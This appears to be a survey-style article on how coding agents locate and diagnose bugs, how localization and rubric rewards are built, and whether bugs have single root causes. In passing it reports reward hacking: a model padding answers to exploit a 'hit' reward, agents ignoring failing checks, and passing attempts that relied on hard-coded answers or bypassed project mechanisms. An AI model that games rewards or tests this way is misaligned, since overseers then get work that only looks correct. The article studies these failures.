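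Language models can instead use the code's structure to move through it. LocAgent, which *Inquest* describes, gives the model a *code graph*, a map of a project's parts and the relations between them, and an index for looking up parts by name. CoSIL builds a graph of function calls as it searches. Other systems combine old and new methods. FlexFL, which *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) compares with several other systems, uses spectrum scores and text search to select candidates, then has a language model inspect them.

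Such a system can start at the error handler, follow the calls back to the parser, and read it. A model that knows how people write dates may notice the swap, even though the counts of test runs point to other code. Researchers have separately tested whether agents make more successful repairs when they are given the fault's location in advance.

### Scoring a list of locations

These systems usually return a ranked list, and researchers score it in several ways. Suppose the reference patch changes two functions, and the agent lists five functions with the right ones in second and fifth place:

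| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | Is the first function on the list right? | no |
| Top-3, "any" | Is at least one right function in the first three? | yes |
| Top-3, "all" | Are all the right functions in the first three? | no |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 ÷ position of the first right function | 0.50 |
| Recall | Share of the right functions that are on the list | 1.00 |
| Precision | Share of the list that is right | 0.40 |
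| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.57 |

Some papers call Top-N "Hit@N". Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of the reciprocal ranks over many bugs. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) reports both the "any" and the "all" version of Top-N. These can differ when a bug's fix touches several places, because an agent that finds only one of them passes the "any" version but fails the "all" version.

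The size of the unit being scored matters even more for distinguishing a root-cause fix from a symptom patch. In GH-13094, the PHP crash, the faulty sum and the dangerous read are a few lines apart in the same function, so the maintainers' repair and the defensive patch would get the same file and function scores. Only line-level scoring could distinguish them, and agents find the right lines less reliably than the right file or function.

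### Turning location into a reward

These scores can also serve as training rewards. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* describes RLocator, which uses measures such as MRR to learn to rank files, and RLFD, which is rewarded for overlap with lines people have labelled as vulnerable. The survey recommends using ranking scores as the main reward only when the task is to locate a bug, not fix it.

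In *SoRFT*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained a model without running any tests. They split bug fixing into four subtasks: naming the files, naming the functions, naming the lines and writing the edit. They took the right answer for each subtask from the change the maintainers had merged. The model first imitated 60,000 worked answers from a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after the researchers had removed those with no overlap with the right answer. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on another 30,000 examples.

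An answer earns nothing if it is empty or names something that was not in the material the model received. Otherwise the reward is an *F-beta score*, a version of F1 with adjustable weight on recall:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1 this is the ordinary F1. Ma and colleagues chose β = 3, which makes missing a faulty file much more costly than listing an innocent one. They also tried a simpler "hit" reward of 1 for any answer that contains at least one right element. For a bug in a single file, the rewards compare as follows:

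| Answer | Hit | F1 | Fβ with β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right file alone | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The right file and 4 others | 1 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| The right file and 19 others | 1 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| One wrong file | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The model soon exploited the hit reward by writing less reasoning and longer answers, since every extra guess raised the chance of including a right one. Under the F-beta reward, its answer length remained stable and it resolved more issues.

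On SWE-bench Verified, the full training raised the share of issues for which a 7-billion-parameter model found the right file from 59.8% to 77.8%. The share rose from 51.2% to 66.4% for functions and from 17.2% to 23.6% for lines. The model resolved 7.6% of issues before this training, 18.0% after imitation and 21.4% after reinforcement learning. Imitation alone did worse than the two stages together, even when Ma and colleagues gave it the same amount of data.

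It is hard to say how much of this came from better localization, because the training also taught the model to write edits in the required format. The share of issues with a usable edit rose from 55.6% to 85.2% after the first stage and to 95.6% after the second, which used reinforcement learning. Among those issues, the model resolved about 21% before reinforcement learning and 22% after it, so most of the second stage's gain could come from fewer malformed patches.

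Later experiments show how closely a model follows the particular score it gets. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) trained a very small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, on several location rewards and tested it on SWE-bench Lite:

| Training | File recall | File precision | File F1 | Function F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 71.7% | 48.5% | 55.1% | 8.0% |
| Then reward for file F1 | 72.7% | 64.8% | 67.3% | 9.5% |
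| Then reward for file F2, which favours recall | 75.8% | 47.0% | 55.5% | 8.9% |
| Then reward for file, class and function F1 | 72.2% | 62.0% | 65.2% | 13.8% |

Compared with the F1 reward, the reward that favours recall raised recall by three points but lowered precision by nearly eighteen. A reward for files alone did little to improve the function score. Adding classes and functions to the reward raised the function score to 13.8% and slightly lowered the file score, but the model was still usually wrong about the function.

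*CodeScout* (2026) applies the same idea to a larger search agent, whose reward is the sum of the F1 scores for files, modules and functions. In early runs with a 14-billion-parameter model, training collapsed. The agent kept searching until it ran out of turns and never submitted an answer, so nearly every reward was zero. Adding a reward of 1 for finishing in exactly the permitted number of turns fixed this.

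### A reward for each level

SoRFT trains the model on the file, function and line subtasks separately. *From Codebase to Culprit (C2C)* (Garg, Yang-Smith and colleagues, 2026) links them into one search. C2C first retrieves files whose content resembles the bug report and its stack trace, the list of function calls that were active when the program failed. Three small ranking models then choose a file, a function in that file and a line in that function.

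Each ranking model earns a reward that depends on where it placed the right answer: 1.0 for first place, then 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, with smaller amounts further down. The total is a weighted sum:

R = λ_file × r_file + λ_func × r_func + λ_line × r_line

The λs are adjustable weights. The function reward counts only if the file was right, and the line reward only if both the file and the function were right. The training procedure that worked most consistently trained the three models separately, each on its own reward. It always gave the function model the right file and the line model the right function, so an earlier model's mistake could not affect a later model's training.

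The alternative is a single reward of 1 when the file, function and line are all correct, and 0 otherwise. This resembles the test reward and has the same weakness. With five candidate files, fifteen functions in each and fifteen lines in each function, a random guess would be right on all three about once in 1,125 tries, so an untrained system would hardly ever see a reward. Garg and colleagues compared the two on bugs from Elasticsearch, a search engine written in Java, and from SWE-bench Verified. The scores are MRR:

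| Level | Elasticsearch, reward per level | Elasticsearch, single reward | SWE-bench, reward per level | SWE-bench, single reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Function | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Line | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The reward per level did better everywhere, and on the Python bugs in SWE-bench, the system found some faulty lines only with this reward. Replacing the levels with one model that picked lines directly cut the line score on Elasticsearch from 0.29 to 0.07.

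These figures overstate how well the whole system works. The test sets contain only 33 and 40 issues. When retrieval missed the faulty file, the researchers added it to the candidates before ranking. This happened often, since retrieval placed a faulty file among its first ten results for only 36% of the Elasticsearch issues and 65% of the SWE-bench issues. The line scores cover only cases in which the chosen function contained a faulty line. C2C also did no better than the older RLocator at choosing the file, as both ranked a right file first in 36.6% of cases on Elasticsearch and 21.7% on SWE-bench. The comparison between rewards is still fair because both versions had the same help.

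### What agents find

Three benchmarks from 2026 score the search separately from the repair. They disagree about what an agent should find.

*FaultLoc* (2026) tests whether agents can find the faulty code. It contains 900 real vulnerabilities from widely used open-source projects, each with a verified proof-of-concept input and the developers' fix. The agent receives a bug report and the input and must name the region responsible. *FaultLoc* reports that even frontier agents reached only 40% overlap with the lines the developers' patches mark as faulty, and often chose the wrong file. Crashes are a hard test of localization because running the input shows where the program stops, which may be far from the defect.

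In *SWE-Explore*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead set the target as the code an agent needs to read. Their benchmark covers 848 issues from 203 projects in ten programming languages. For each issue, they collected at least two successful trajectories from strong agents and took the lines that the agents had read in every trajectory. A language model then added a few other passages that seemed essential, and the researchers checked the result by hand. The target is much larger than a patch, averaging 1,578 lines in 4.3 files, while the reference patches change 1.4 files on average.

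Each system returns its five most relevant regions of code. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, five general coding agents, among them Claude Code and Codex, gave much the same results:

| System | Share of relevant files found | Line recall | Line precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search (BM25) | 8% | 2% | 6% |
| Five general coding agents | 64–68% | 14–19% | 49–60% |
| LocAgent | 54% | 19% | 64% |
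| CoSIL | 54% | 79% | 58% |

The agents reached most of the relevant files but named few of the relevant lines in them, partly because their answers were short. Their recall hardly changes when only the first 500 lines of an answer count, so they must usually have named fewer than 500 lines, which is too few to cover 1,578 relevant ones. CoSIL named far more code, but even in its first 500 lines it found 41% of the relevant lines, more than twice the general agents' share. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that its repeated search of the call graph explains this.

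For *ContextBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), experienced developers marked by hand the code needed to resolve 1,136 issues from 66 projects. They started from the reference patch and traced the functions, classes and data it depends on. To check that the developers had marked enough, the researchers gave GPT-5 only the marked code and accepted the selection if one of about five attempts produced a patch that passed the tests. A second developer then removed any unnecessary code. If the attempts failed, other developers marked the code again, and the group agreed on a final version.

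Instead of asking for a list, the benchmark records every piece of code that the agent opens while it works on the issue. Before submitting its patch, the agent also declares which code it considers essential. On a subset of 500 tasks, four models running in mini-SWE-agent produced these results:

| Model | Line recall | Line precision | Usage drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61% | 30% | 0.18 |
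| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 37% | 0.20 |
| Devstral 2 | 40% | 49% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 53% | 0.43 |

*Usage drop* measures how much of the code an agent found went unused when it wrote the patch. The drop was severe for two of the models, and Li and colleagues think it explains why those models resolved fewer issues. All four models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since come out.

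Mini-SWE-agent opened about 60% of the necessary lines in ContextBench with GPT-5, but named only 15% of the relevant lines in SWE-Explore with the newer GPT-5.4. The two benchmarks define relevant code differently, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, the gap, like the usage drop, suggests that agents often open the right code but fail to identify it as relevant. If so, training should reward them for identifying the relevant code among what they have read, because rewarding recall alone would mostly teach them to open more files.

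Specialized search tools don't reliably help agents find the faulty code. In ContextBench, mini-SWE-agent scored a file F1 of 0.63 using its ordinary command line, while Prometheus, which searches a graph of the project, scored 0.40. CoSIL's success in SWE-Explore therefore can't be attributed to graphs in general.

### The limits of a location reward

All the rewards described here treat the maintainers' patch as the right answer. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an issue often has several correct solutions and that their reward can count a valid one as a failure. They suggest adding test results to the reward. The results from ContextBench are somewhat reassuring, because for 82 issues with two different patches that passed the tests, the code needed for each patch overlapped by 95% on average. But the researchers had chosen patches that were equivalent in meaning, so the result may not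 apply to repairs that solve the problem in another part of the program.

A location reward may also be unnecessary once a model searches well. The model in *Kimi-Dev* (2025) was already strong at localization after its earlier training, and its developers used reinforcement learning only for the editing stage, with the plain test reward. They still ran the search several times per task and trained the editing on the different files it suggested, so the model had to cope with imperfect locations.

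An agent can find the faulty line and still write the wrong fix. In the date program, it could edit the faulty line in the parser to swap the day and month back only when the month comes out above 12. This would repair 25 December but leave 3 April wrong, and the agent would still get full credit for finding the right location. To choose the right change, the agent has to understand that the parser reads the two numbers in the wrong order.

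In *KernelDiag* (2026), an agent diagnoses crashes in operating-system kernels. It works backward from the crash through a graph of the evidence, looking for the earliest point where something goes wrong rather than the code nearest the crash. It may name a function as the root cause only if it can explain, from the evidence, how the function's code creates the faulty state and how that state leads to the crash.

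## The view that the diagnosis itself should be rewarded

The parser in the date program swaps the day and the month in every date. An agent that adds a special case for days above 12 has edited the right line but misunderstood the failure. Several groups therefore try to reward the explanation of a failure, or at least the behaviour that tends to produce a good explanation.

The test reward can't credit the diagnosis, because it depends only on the final patch. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which describes tools for training open agents, points out that an agent can ignore a failing check, submit its patch anyway and get the same reward as one that reproduced the bug and verified the fix. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes passing attempts that relied on hard-coded answers or bypassed the project's own mechanisms. The test reward also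 gives 0 to an agent that traces a failure to its cause but makes a slip in the patch.

### Testing an explanation

In Zeller's account of debugging, a programmer must test a diagnosis even if it is plausible. The diagnosis takes the form of a *cause-effect chain*, a series of facts about a failing run, each of which causes the next. The programmer tests each link by changing it and rerunning the program.

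*Delta debugging*, which Zeller published in 1999, automates these experiments. It starts from a run that passes, a run that fails and the differences between them. It applies half of the differences to the passing run and reruns the program. If the program now fails, the search continues within that half. Otherwise, it tries the other half. If neither half causes the failure alone, it tries smaller pieces and combinations of them. Suppose the date program fails on a file of eight dates. The first four dates cause no error, the last four do, and a few more runs narrow the cause to 25 December.

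The same procedure works on values in memory. Compare a run on 5 May, which passes, with the run on 25 December, and copy one value at a time from the failing run into the passing one:

| Point in the run | 5 May | 25 December | Value that makes the passing run fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the parser | 5 and 5 | 25 and 12 | 25 as the first number |
| After the parser | day 5, month 5 | day 12, month 25 | 25 as the month |
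| At the error handler | accepted | rejected | the rejection |

Changing the first number to 25 produces the error, but changing the second to 12 does not. Likewise, setting the month to 25 after the parser has run produces the error, but setting the day to 12 does not. So a first number of 25 becomes a month of 25, which is then rejected.

Not every cause in this chain is a mistake. The number 25 is correctly the day in the file, but it has wrongly become the month after the parser, so the defect must lie between these two points. The experiments alone can't show this, because someone has to know that there is no month 25.

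An explanation of the bug, unlike its location, also lets the agent predict what will happen with other inputs. If the parser swaps the day and month, it should read 3 April as 4 March, but if it only mishandles days above 12, it should read 3 April correctly. The agent can distinguish the two explanations with a single run, and it is much less likely to write the special case if it does this before editing.

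Most training methods built around diagnosis have a language model read the record of an attempt and grade it, rather than checking explanations in this way. This takes fewer resources but leaves more to the grader's judgement.

### Comparing attempts with the same test result

Wu and colleagues have the model in training judge its own attempts, a method they call Behavioral Self-Rewarding. The tests still decide which attempts pass, and the model only compares attempts that had the same result. For each training task:

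1. The model makes eight attempts without seeing the reference patch. The harness tests each patch and separates the passing attempts from the failing ones.
2. The harness shortens each trajectory. It keeps the commands and edits, cuts long outputs and removes the model's written reasoning. It adds a few counts, such as how many commands the agent ran after its last edit.
3. The model reads two shortened trajectories from the same group, together with the issue and the reference patch. It picks the better attempt and calls its preference slight, clear or strong. Eight attempts in one group require 20 comparisons, because a tournament schedule leaves out some of the 28 possible pairs.
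4. A Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning match results into ratings, gives each attempt a score. It estimates the chance that attempt i beats attempt j as 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)), where s is the score. Strong preferences count three times as much as slight ones.
5. The harness converts the scores into a number q between −1 and 1 for each attempt. Attempts close to the group's average, within half a standard deviation, get 0.

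The reward then combines the test result with q:

- passing attempt: 1 + a₁ × q
- failing attempt: a₀ × q

The constants a₁ and a₀ set the size of the bonus or penalty. A passing attempt earns at least 1 − a₁, and a failing attempt earns at most a₀. Wu and colleagues require a₀ + a₁ < 1, which ensures that every passing attempt scores higher than every failing one. If both constants were 0.6, a failing attempt could earn 0.6 while a passing one earned 0.4.

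In the main experiments, a₀ is 0.15 and a₁ is 0. Suppose four attempts all fail, and the model ranks one clearly highest and one clearly lowest. Their rewards are 0.15, 0, 0 and −0.15. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other attempts, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The advantages are therefore 0.20, 0, 0 and −0.20, whereas the test reward would give four zeros. Under the test reward, a lone passing attempt in a group of four would have an advantage of 1.00, so the bonus is fairly small by comparison.

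The conversion in step 5 can remove the bonus from a single outstanding attempt, because it subtracts the average of the scores outside the middle band. If one attempt stands out and at least three others tie, only the outstanding attempt lies outside the band. Its score is then equal to the average, so the subtraction leaves zero and no attempt gets a bonus. Exact ties are probably uncommon, since the model must always pick a winner, but near-ties in a large group can have the same effect.

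Wu and colleagues trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters and evaluated each three times, on SWE-bench Verified and on 300 issues from a newer benchmark, SWE-bench-Live:

| Model and training steps | Verified, tests only | Verified, with bonus | Live, tests only | Live, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, 270 steps | 31.0% | 33.2% | 7.1% | 8.7% |
| 14 billion, 400 steps | 32.1% | 34.7% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
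| 32 billion, 270 steps | 34.4% | 35.5% | 7.7% | 8.6% |

The gains are small but appear in every row. Random bonuses of the same size didn't improve the 14-billion-parameter model, which resolved 30.9% with them, so the content of the judgements seems to matter. The comparisons added about 20% to the training time, but longer training without them was less effective: 400 steps on the test reward gave 32.1%, while 270 steps with the bonus gave 33.2%. The reported spread of at most 1.7 points on SWE-bench Verified comes from re-evaluating the same trained model, and a second training run might vary more.

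The trained agent's habits changed only slightly. It opened a relevant file before its first edit in 74.8% of attempts, compared with 73.3% without the bonus, and its rate of testing after an edit rose from 30.1% to 31.1%.

### Where the root cause drops out of the reward

The model's instructions for comparing two passing attempts list five criteria. One, called "root-cause alignment", is whether the patch addressed the root cause or only matched the symptom. The others are investigating the right code, using evidence, working efficiently and avoiding damage to other features. The instructions for failing attempts have no root-cause criterion.

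In the main setting, a₁ is 0, so the model never compares passing attempts and the criterion has no effect. Take the four attempts at GH-13094 again, with only the crashing call and PHP's older tests to judge them. One attempt repairs the faulty sum, one adds the defensive check, and two fail. Suppose that the model would always prefer the repair. The attempts get these advantages:

| Attempt | Tests only | Main setting | Both bonuses at 0.15 |
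|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Defensive patch | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Better failing attempt | −0.67 | −0.47 | −0.47 |
| Worse failing attempt | −0.67 | −0.87 | −0.87 |

The main setting scores the two failures differently but gives the repair and the symptom patch the same reward. Even with both bonuses, training encourages the symptom patch, because a passing attempt must always score higher than a failing one. The symptom patch can get a negative advantage only when most or all of the attempts pass.

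Wu and colleagues did try the other settings, with the 14-billion-parameter model and 270 training steps:

| Attempts that get a bonus | Resolved on average | Resolved at least once in three tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 45.0% |
| Passing only | 32.0% | 44.0% |
| Passing and failing | 33.1% | 44.6% |
| Failing only | 33.2% | 46.6% |

Adding a bonus for passing attempts to the bonus for failing ones did not increase the number of patches that passed the tests, so the main setting leaves it out. But that number would also stay the same if the added bonus led the model to write a root-cause fix where it used to write a passing symptom patch. Checking for that would require running the patches on stricter tests or examining them by hand.

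The agent may still learn some diagnosis from failing attempts in the main setting. In those attempts, the model looks for progress towards the mechanism behind the bug and for checks that distinguish between possible causes, such as the run on 3 April. An agent that learns to make such checks may write fewer special cases, although the reward does not penalise special cases that pass.

The judge also sees little of the agent's explanation. The harness removes the agent's reasoning and leaves its actions, even though the root-cause criterion covers whether that reasoning explains why the fix should work. Removing the reasoning keeps an agent from winning with a persuasive story, but it also means the judge can't tell an agent that understood the bug from one that guessed the same edit, unless the first ran a check that showed its understanding.

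In an example from Wu and colleagues, both attempts failed. One added a check to the class named in the issue, and the other changed a more general class and got stuck on import errors. The judge model strongly preferred the first, largely because it edited what the judge considered the correct place, which comes close to a location reward. The judge's choices agreed only moderately with those of a stronger model, Kimi K2.5, and agreement fell somewhat late in training.

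### Grading against written criteria

A *rubric reward* comes from a model that scores each attempt against written criteria, rather than comparing it with another attempt. Huang and colleagues, at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, and Peng and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft Research, both use one. So do Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, whose criteria differ from issue to issue. The last column gives results on SWE-bench Verified with the test reward and then with the rubric reward:

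| Source | Grader | What it scores | Weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Model trained on human annotations | Diagnosing and reproducing the fault, checking the fix, working methods | Not published | Not measured separately |
| Han and colleagues | Model trained on pairs of attempts | Place and kind of edit, orderly work, number of steps | Less than half of the reward | 61.1% to 63.5% |
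| Peng and colleagues | Language model that sees the reference patch | The fix, and the agent's own tests and checks | 0.15 of the rubric score for the fix, 0.85 for the checks | 69.1% to 69.7% |

Huang and colleagues come closest to asking for a diagnosis. They turned recurring failures in real trajectories into criteria. One criterion flags an agent that changes the code without trying to reproduce the bug or debug it. Another covers an agent that correctly identifies the root cause by reading the code, its tests or its history, without reproducing the bug. Others flag an agent that never checks its fix against the reported failure or never runs the project's relevant tests.

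An untrained model didn't apply these criteria consistently, so Huang and colleagues trained a separate judge. People marked which criteria applied to each recorded trajectory, and the judge earned this reward for its own list:

reward = share of the marked criteria it found − λ × number of criteria it wrongly added

The λ term penalizes the judge for marking a criterion that doesn't apply. If people marked four criteria and the judge marked three of those plus one that they hadn't, it earned 0.75 − λ. This gives the judge a human standard for deciding whether an agent diagnosed the bug. The finished coding model resolved 65.2% of SWE-bench Pro, but without a comparison run, nobody can tell how much the rubric contributed.

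The same group also grades the recorded trajectories that its models learn to imitate, including the agent's reasoning before it edits. It removes or gives less weight to attempts that used a shortcut along the way, so shortcuts have less influence on the model before reinforcement learning starts.

Han and colleagues, at the phone maker vivo, have a language model write the rubric for each issue. It names the files or functions that should matter and the kind of change to expect, and it sets limits on repeated work and on the number of steps. For GH-13094, it could require a change to how range() chooses between numbers and characters, which the defensive patch doesn't make. A trained grader gives the whole attempt a score s between 0 and 1, and the reward is:

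- passing attempt: γ + (1 − γ) × s
- failing attempt: (1 − γ) × s

The constant γ lies between ½ and 1, so a passing attempt always earns a higher reward than a failing one here too. Unlike in Wu and colleagues' main setting, the rubric also ranks passing attempts. Suppose γ is 0.7 and all four attempts at GH-13094 pass, one with the repair and three with the defensive check. If the grader gives the repair 0.9 and each of the others 0.4, their rewards are 0.97 and 0.82. Han and colleagues use GRPO, which turns these into advantages of 1.73 and −0.58, the same as the developer's test would have produced.

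But GRPO would also produce these advantages if the scores were 0.41 and 0.40, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. When every attempt passes, a trivial preference for a shorter trajectory can therefore influence training as strongly as a failed test. Behavioral Self-Rewarding also rescales its scores within each group, so a slight preference can still receive the full bonus. However, the bonus stays small compared with a test result, because it is at most 0.15 in the main setting and the method doesn't divide by the standard deviation when it calculates advantages.

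Han and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model scored 2.4 points higher when trained with the rubric reward than with the test reward, and a 4-billion-parameter model scored 38.9% rather than 36.2%. The smaller model resolved 37.8% before reinforcement learning, so the test reward made it worse, and much of the rubric's advantage came from avoiding that loss. Both models also used about 10% fewer tokens with the rubric reward. These gains could come from better localization or less wasted work, since the rubric rewards both and has no criterion for explaining the failure.

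Peng and colleagues look for understanding in the agent's tests instead. Their judge gives seven scores, one for the fix and six for the agent's own checks. The largest weight goes to whether the agent's test reproduces the behaviour in the issue. The judge receives the reference patch and the names of the official tests, but is instructed not to require the same edit. It should mark an agent down for ignoring a failure or misreporting a result, but not just because an error appeared, since errors are normal during debugging.

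This rubric could distinguish the two PHP patches if the judge detects that a test for the crash alone doesn't check the list of numbers. But a single attempt can contain the right test and a poor explanation, or the reverse. The measured gain over the test reward is also only 0.6 percentage points, or three issues out of 500. Peng and colleagues cite the rise in the judge's average score to 0.76 during training as evidence that the agent's checking improved along with its success rate. But the training was meant to raise that score, so an independent measure of the agent's checking would be stronger evidence.

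Peng and colleagues also recover diagnostic work from failed attempts before reinforcement learning begins. A stronger model rereads each failed attempt, knowing how it ended, and estimates at key steps how likely the agent was to succeed from there. The agent in training then imitates only the stretches where this estimate rises by at least 0.05 at each step. These stretches are often two steps long and include finding the right file or working out part of the cause.

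### Scoring the causal path

Yang, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents*, score the causal chain directly. Their agents investigate failures in large computer systems rather than repair code. In these systems, a fault in one component can spread to others before anyone notices. The agent inspects one component after another and reports where the fault began and how it spread.

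A language model compares this report with the known path from the symptom to the root cause. The resulting score, *Fault Propagation Chain Accuracy*, is the F1 score for that path, from 0 to 100. A separate score is 100 if the agent names the right root cause and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a payment service fails, which breaks the checkout, which causes errors on a shop's website. One agent names the payment service and the website but leaves out the checkout. Another blames the checkout and never reaches the payment service. If the judge counts components, each agent has found two of the three and named nothing wrong:

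| Agent's report | Path score | Root-cause score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment service → website | 80 | 100 | 90 |
| Checkout → website | 80 | 0 | 40 |

The path score alone doesn't distinguish a gap in the middle of the chain from a failure to reach its start. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried averaging the two scores, and the policy they selected for their main tests uses both.

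They rank 819 recorded investigations and fit a small reward model that gives higher totals to the better ones. They use this model to train a separate policy, which suggests components for the agent to inspect next, removes unpromising ones or changes their order. They don't use the scores to train the language model itself. They tested the guided agent on six failure scenarios, running each one 15 times.

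Agents guided by this learned reward ranked best on average. When the policy was rewarded only for naming the right root cause, the results were often close to those of the unguided agent. This fits the idea that the path carries useful information, but the learned reward also gives credit at every step, while the root-cause reward arrives only at the end. The improvement could come from more frequent feedback rather than from scoring the path, and six scenarios are too few to tell. The guided agents also did better on faults in the application's code without further training, though they still only diagnosed them.

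Using a path score for code repair would require knowing the path from the defect to the failing test for each bug. Yang and colleagues have known paths because the benchmark's creators caused many of the failures deliberately. SWE-bench records the maintainers' patch but not the path. Training tasks with planted bugs are more promising. Han and colleagues built about 60,000 tasks by having a language model insert bugs into working projects, so they know where each defect is. Delta debugging could then trace the path by experiment, comparing the working and broken versions, and an agent's diagnosis could be scored against that path without relying on a model to judge it. However, a real bug may have several reasonable places to interrupt the path, whereas a planted bug has one defect by design.

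## The view that many bugs have no single root cause

Sceptics doubt that bugs in ordinary software resemble planted ones. A failure usually needs several conditions at once, and removing any one of them prevents it. Which condition counts as the root cause depends on what the programmers meant the code to do and who is allowed to change it. An agent often can't tell either from the code.

### Three repairs for one crash

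Suppose an online shop written in Python has a function, find_discount, that looks up a customer in a table and returns the discount, such as 0.2 for 20%. If the customer isn't in the table, it returns None, Python's value for "nothing". The checkout multiplies the price by 1 − find_discount(customer). For a new customer, this means subtracting None from 1, which Python can't do, so the program crashes. The documentation says only that the function looks up a customer's discount.

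The crash happens because the new customer isn't in the table, the function returns None for missing customers, and the checkout uses the result without checking it. Changing any one of these lets the sale go through at full price:

| Repair | Right if | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The sign-up code enters every new customer with a discount of 0 | Every customer belongs in the table | Somebody must also add the customers who are already missing |
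| find_discount returns 0 for a missing customer | "No discount" and "a discount of 0" mean the same | A page that offers a first discount to anyone with None stops working |
| The checkout charges the full price if it gets None | None is a legitimate answer | Every other piece of code that calls the function needs the same check |

Suppose the invoice code does the same calculation and crashes for the same customers. If returning None was a mistake, the shop has one defect with two symptoms, and a None check in the checkout code only patches a symptom. If None is a legitimate answer, the shop has two defects, and the same check fully repairs one of them. We can't use the working definition of a root cause, as the defect whose repair removes a failure and its variants, to choose between these descriptions, because someone first has to decide whether the invoice crash is a variant or a separate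 bug.

### Why experiments can't settle the question

*Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* (Zeller, 2003) distinguishes causes from errors. Experiments can establish a cause, but an error is a departure from what is correct, so finding one requires a standard of correctness. When a computer catches a virus from an e-mail, the virus code causes the infection, but it isn't an error, because an e-mail may contain anything. Without a formal specification, Zeller writes, "there are no errors, only surprises", and programmers must decide which surprises they want.

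Experiments also identify too many causes, because removing either the checkout code or the electricity would stop the shop from crashing. Zeller therefore looks for the smallest difference between a situation where the failure occurs and one where it doesn't. This excludes the electricity, but it doesn't help choose between the three repairs, since each might take a line or two.

*Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) notes that users and developers often disagree about what counts as a bug, for instance when an error message is clear to the developer but confusing to the user.

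Even when the specification is complete, a bug can have more than one possible fix in different places. *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement* (Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili, 2016) describes a program that should add up elements 1 to N of a list but adds up elements 0 to N − 1. With N = 3 and the values 5, 1, 2 and 4, it should return 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 but returns 5 + 1 + 2 = 8. A programmer can start and end the loop one step later, or keep the loop and read the next element each time. Either change alone makes the program correct, but making both breaks it again because the program then skips the 1 and reads past the end of the list.

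Diallo and colleagues call a part of a program a fault if replacing it can make the program correct on more inputs without losing any it already handled. By this definition the program has two faults, but after a programmer repairs one, the other is no longer a fault.

### What professional programmers agree on

Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues (2017), in *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, measured how far people agree in practice. They gave eleven professional software engineers and one researcher 27 real bugs from find and grep, two widely used command-line C programs. For each bug, the participants got a short report, the code and a failing test, then identified the responsible code, explained the failure and wrote a patch. The results became a benchmark called DBGBench.

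On average, 10 of the 12 participants gave essentially the same diagnosis, but they agreed less about the repair. For 18 of the 27 bugs, at least one correct fix was conceptually different from the maintainers' own.

In one of these bugs, the command `find -mtime -2` should have listed files less than two days old but listed files exactly two days old. A function that reads the minus sign also moves a pointer past it. The program calls this function twice on the same text, so the second call reads 2 instead of −2. Some participants gave the first call a copy of the pointer, and others moved the pointer back afterwards. The maintainers saved the pointer's position and restored it before the second call, which only required adding lines.

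A typical diagnosis referred to ten statements, often spread over several functions or files, and only 69% of the patches changed any statement in the agreed diagnosis. This supports the sceptics' claim that where to repair a bug is partly a matter of choice, but not the stronger claim that the explanation is a matter of opinion too. Böhme and colleagues argue that researchers can treat the agreed diagnosis as the correct one, though they don't claim that their results extend beyond these two programs.

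Agreement on the diagnosis didn't prevent wrong patches. Of 290 patches, 282 (97%) passed the failing test, but only 182 (63%) passed a code review by two researchers. Of the 108 that failed, 60 broke something that had worked, 22 only partly fixed the bug, 19 treated the symptom, and 7 changed something that the participant should have left alone, such as a third-party library.

Language models also repair the same bug in different places. *From Finding to Fixing* compared successful patches by the same model for the same bug, from runs with different hints, or none, about where to look. Its second benchmark, Defects4J, is a collection of real Java bugs:

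| Benchmark | Cases with at least two successful patches | Changed lines differ | Changed files differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,095 | 39.3% | 11.6% |
| Defects4J | 1,851 | 44.7% | 9.9% |

A patch counted as "successful" if it passed the benchmark's tests, so some of these pairs may consist of a repair and a symptom patch. The hints may also have steered the model to different places. Still, the patches changed the same files in about nine cases out of ten, so they mostly differed in where they made changes within a file.

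### The argument from accident research

Some sceptics reject the idea of a root cause altogether. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Richard Cook writes about hospitals, transport and power generation, where people build layers of defence such as backup equipment, training and procedures. These layers usually stop a single fault, so a disaster needs several small failures to coincide, each necessary but none sufficient alone. Cook concludes that attributing an accident to a root cause is "fundamentally wrong", and that the habit comes from a need to blame something specific. A Kitchen Soap blog post, also titled *How Complex Systems Fail*, applies his argument to large websites, though its author expects the point about root causes to be controversial there.

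Someone applying Cook's view to the shop's crash might add that no test covered a new customer, that a reviewer approved the checkout code, and that the documentation never mentioned None. A one-line fix leaves all of this unchanged, so another function that returns None could cause the same problem.

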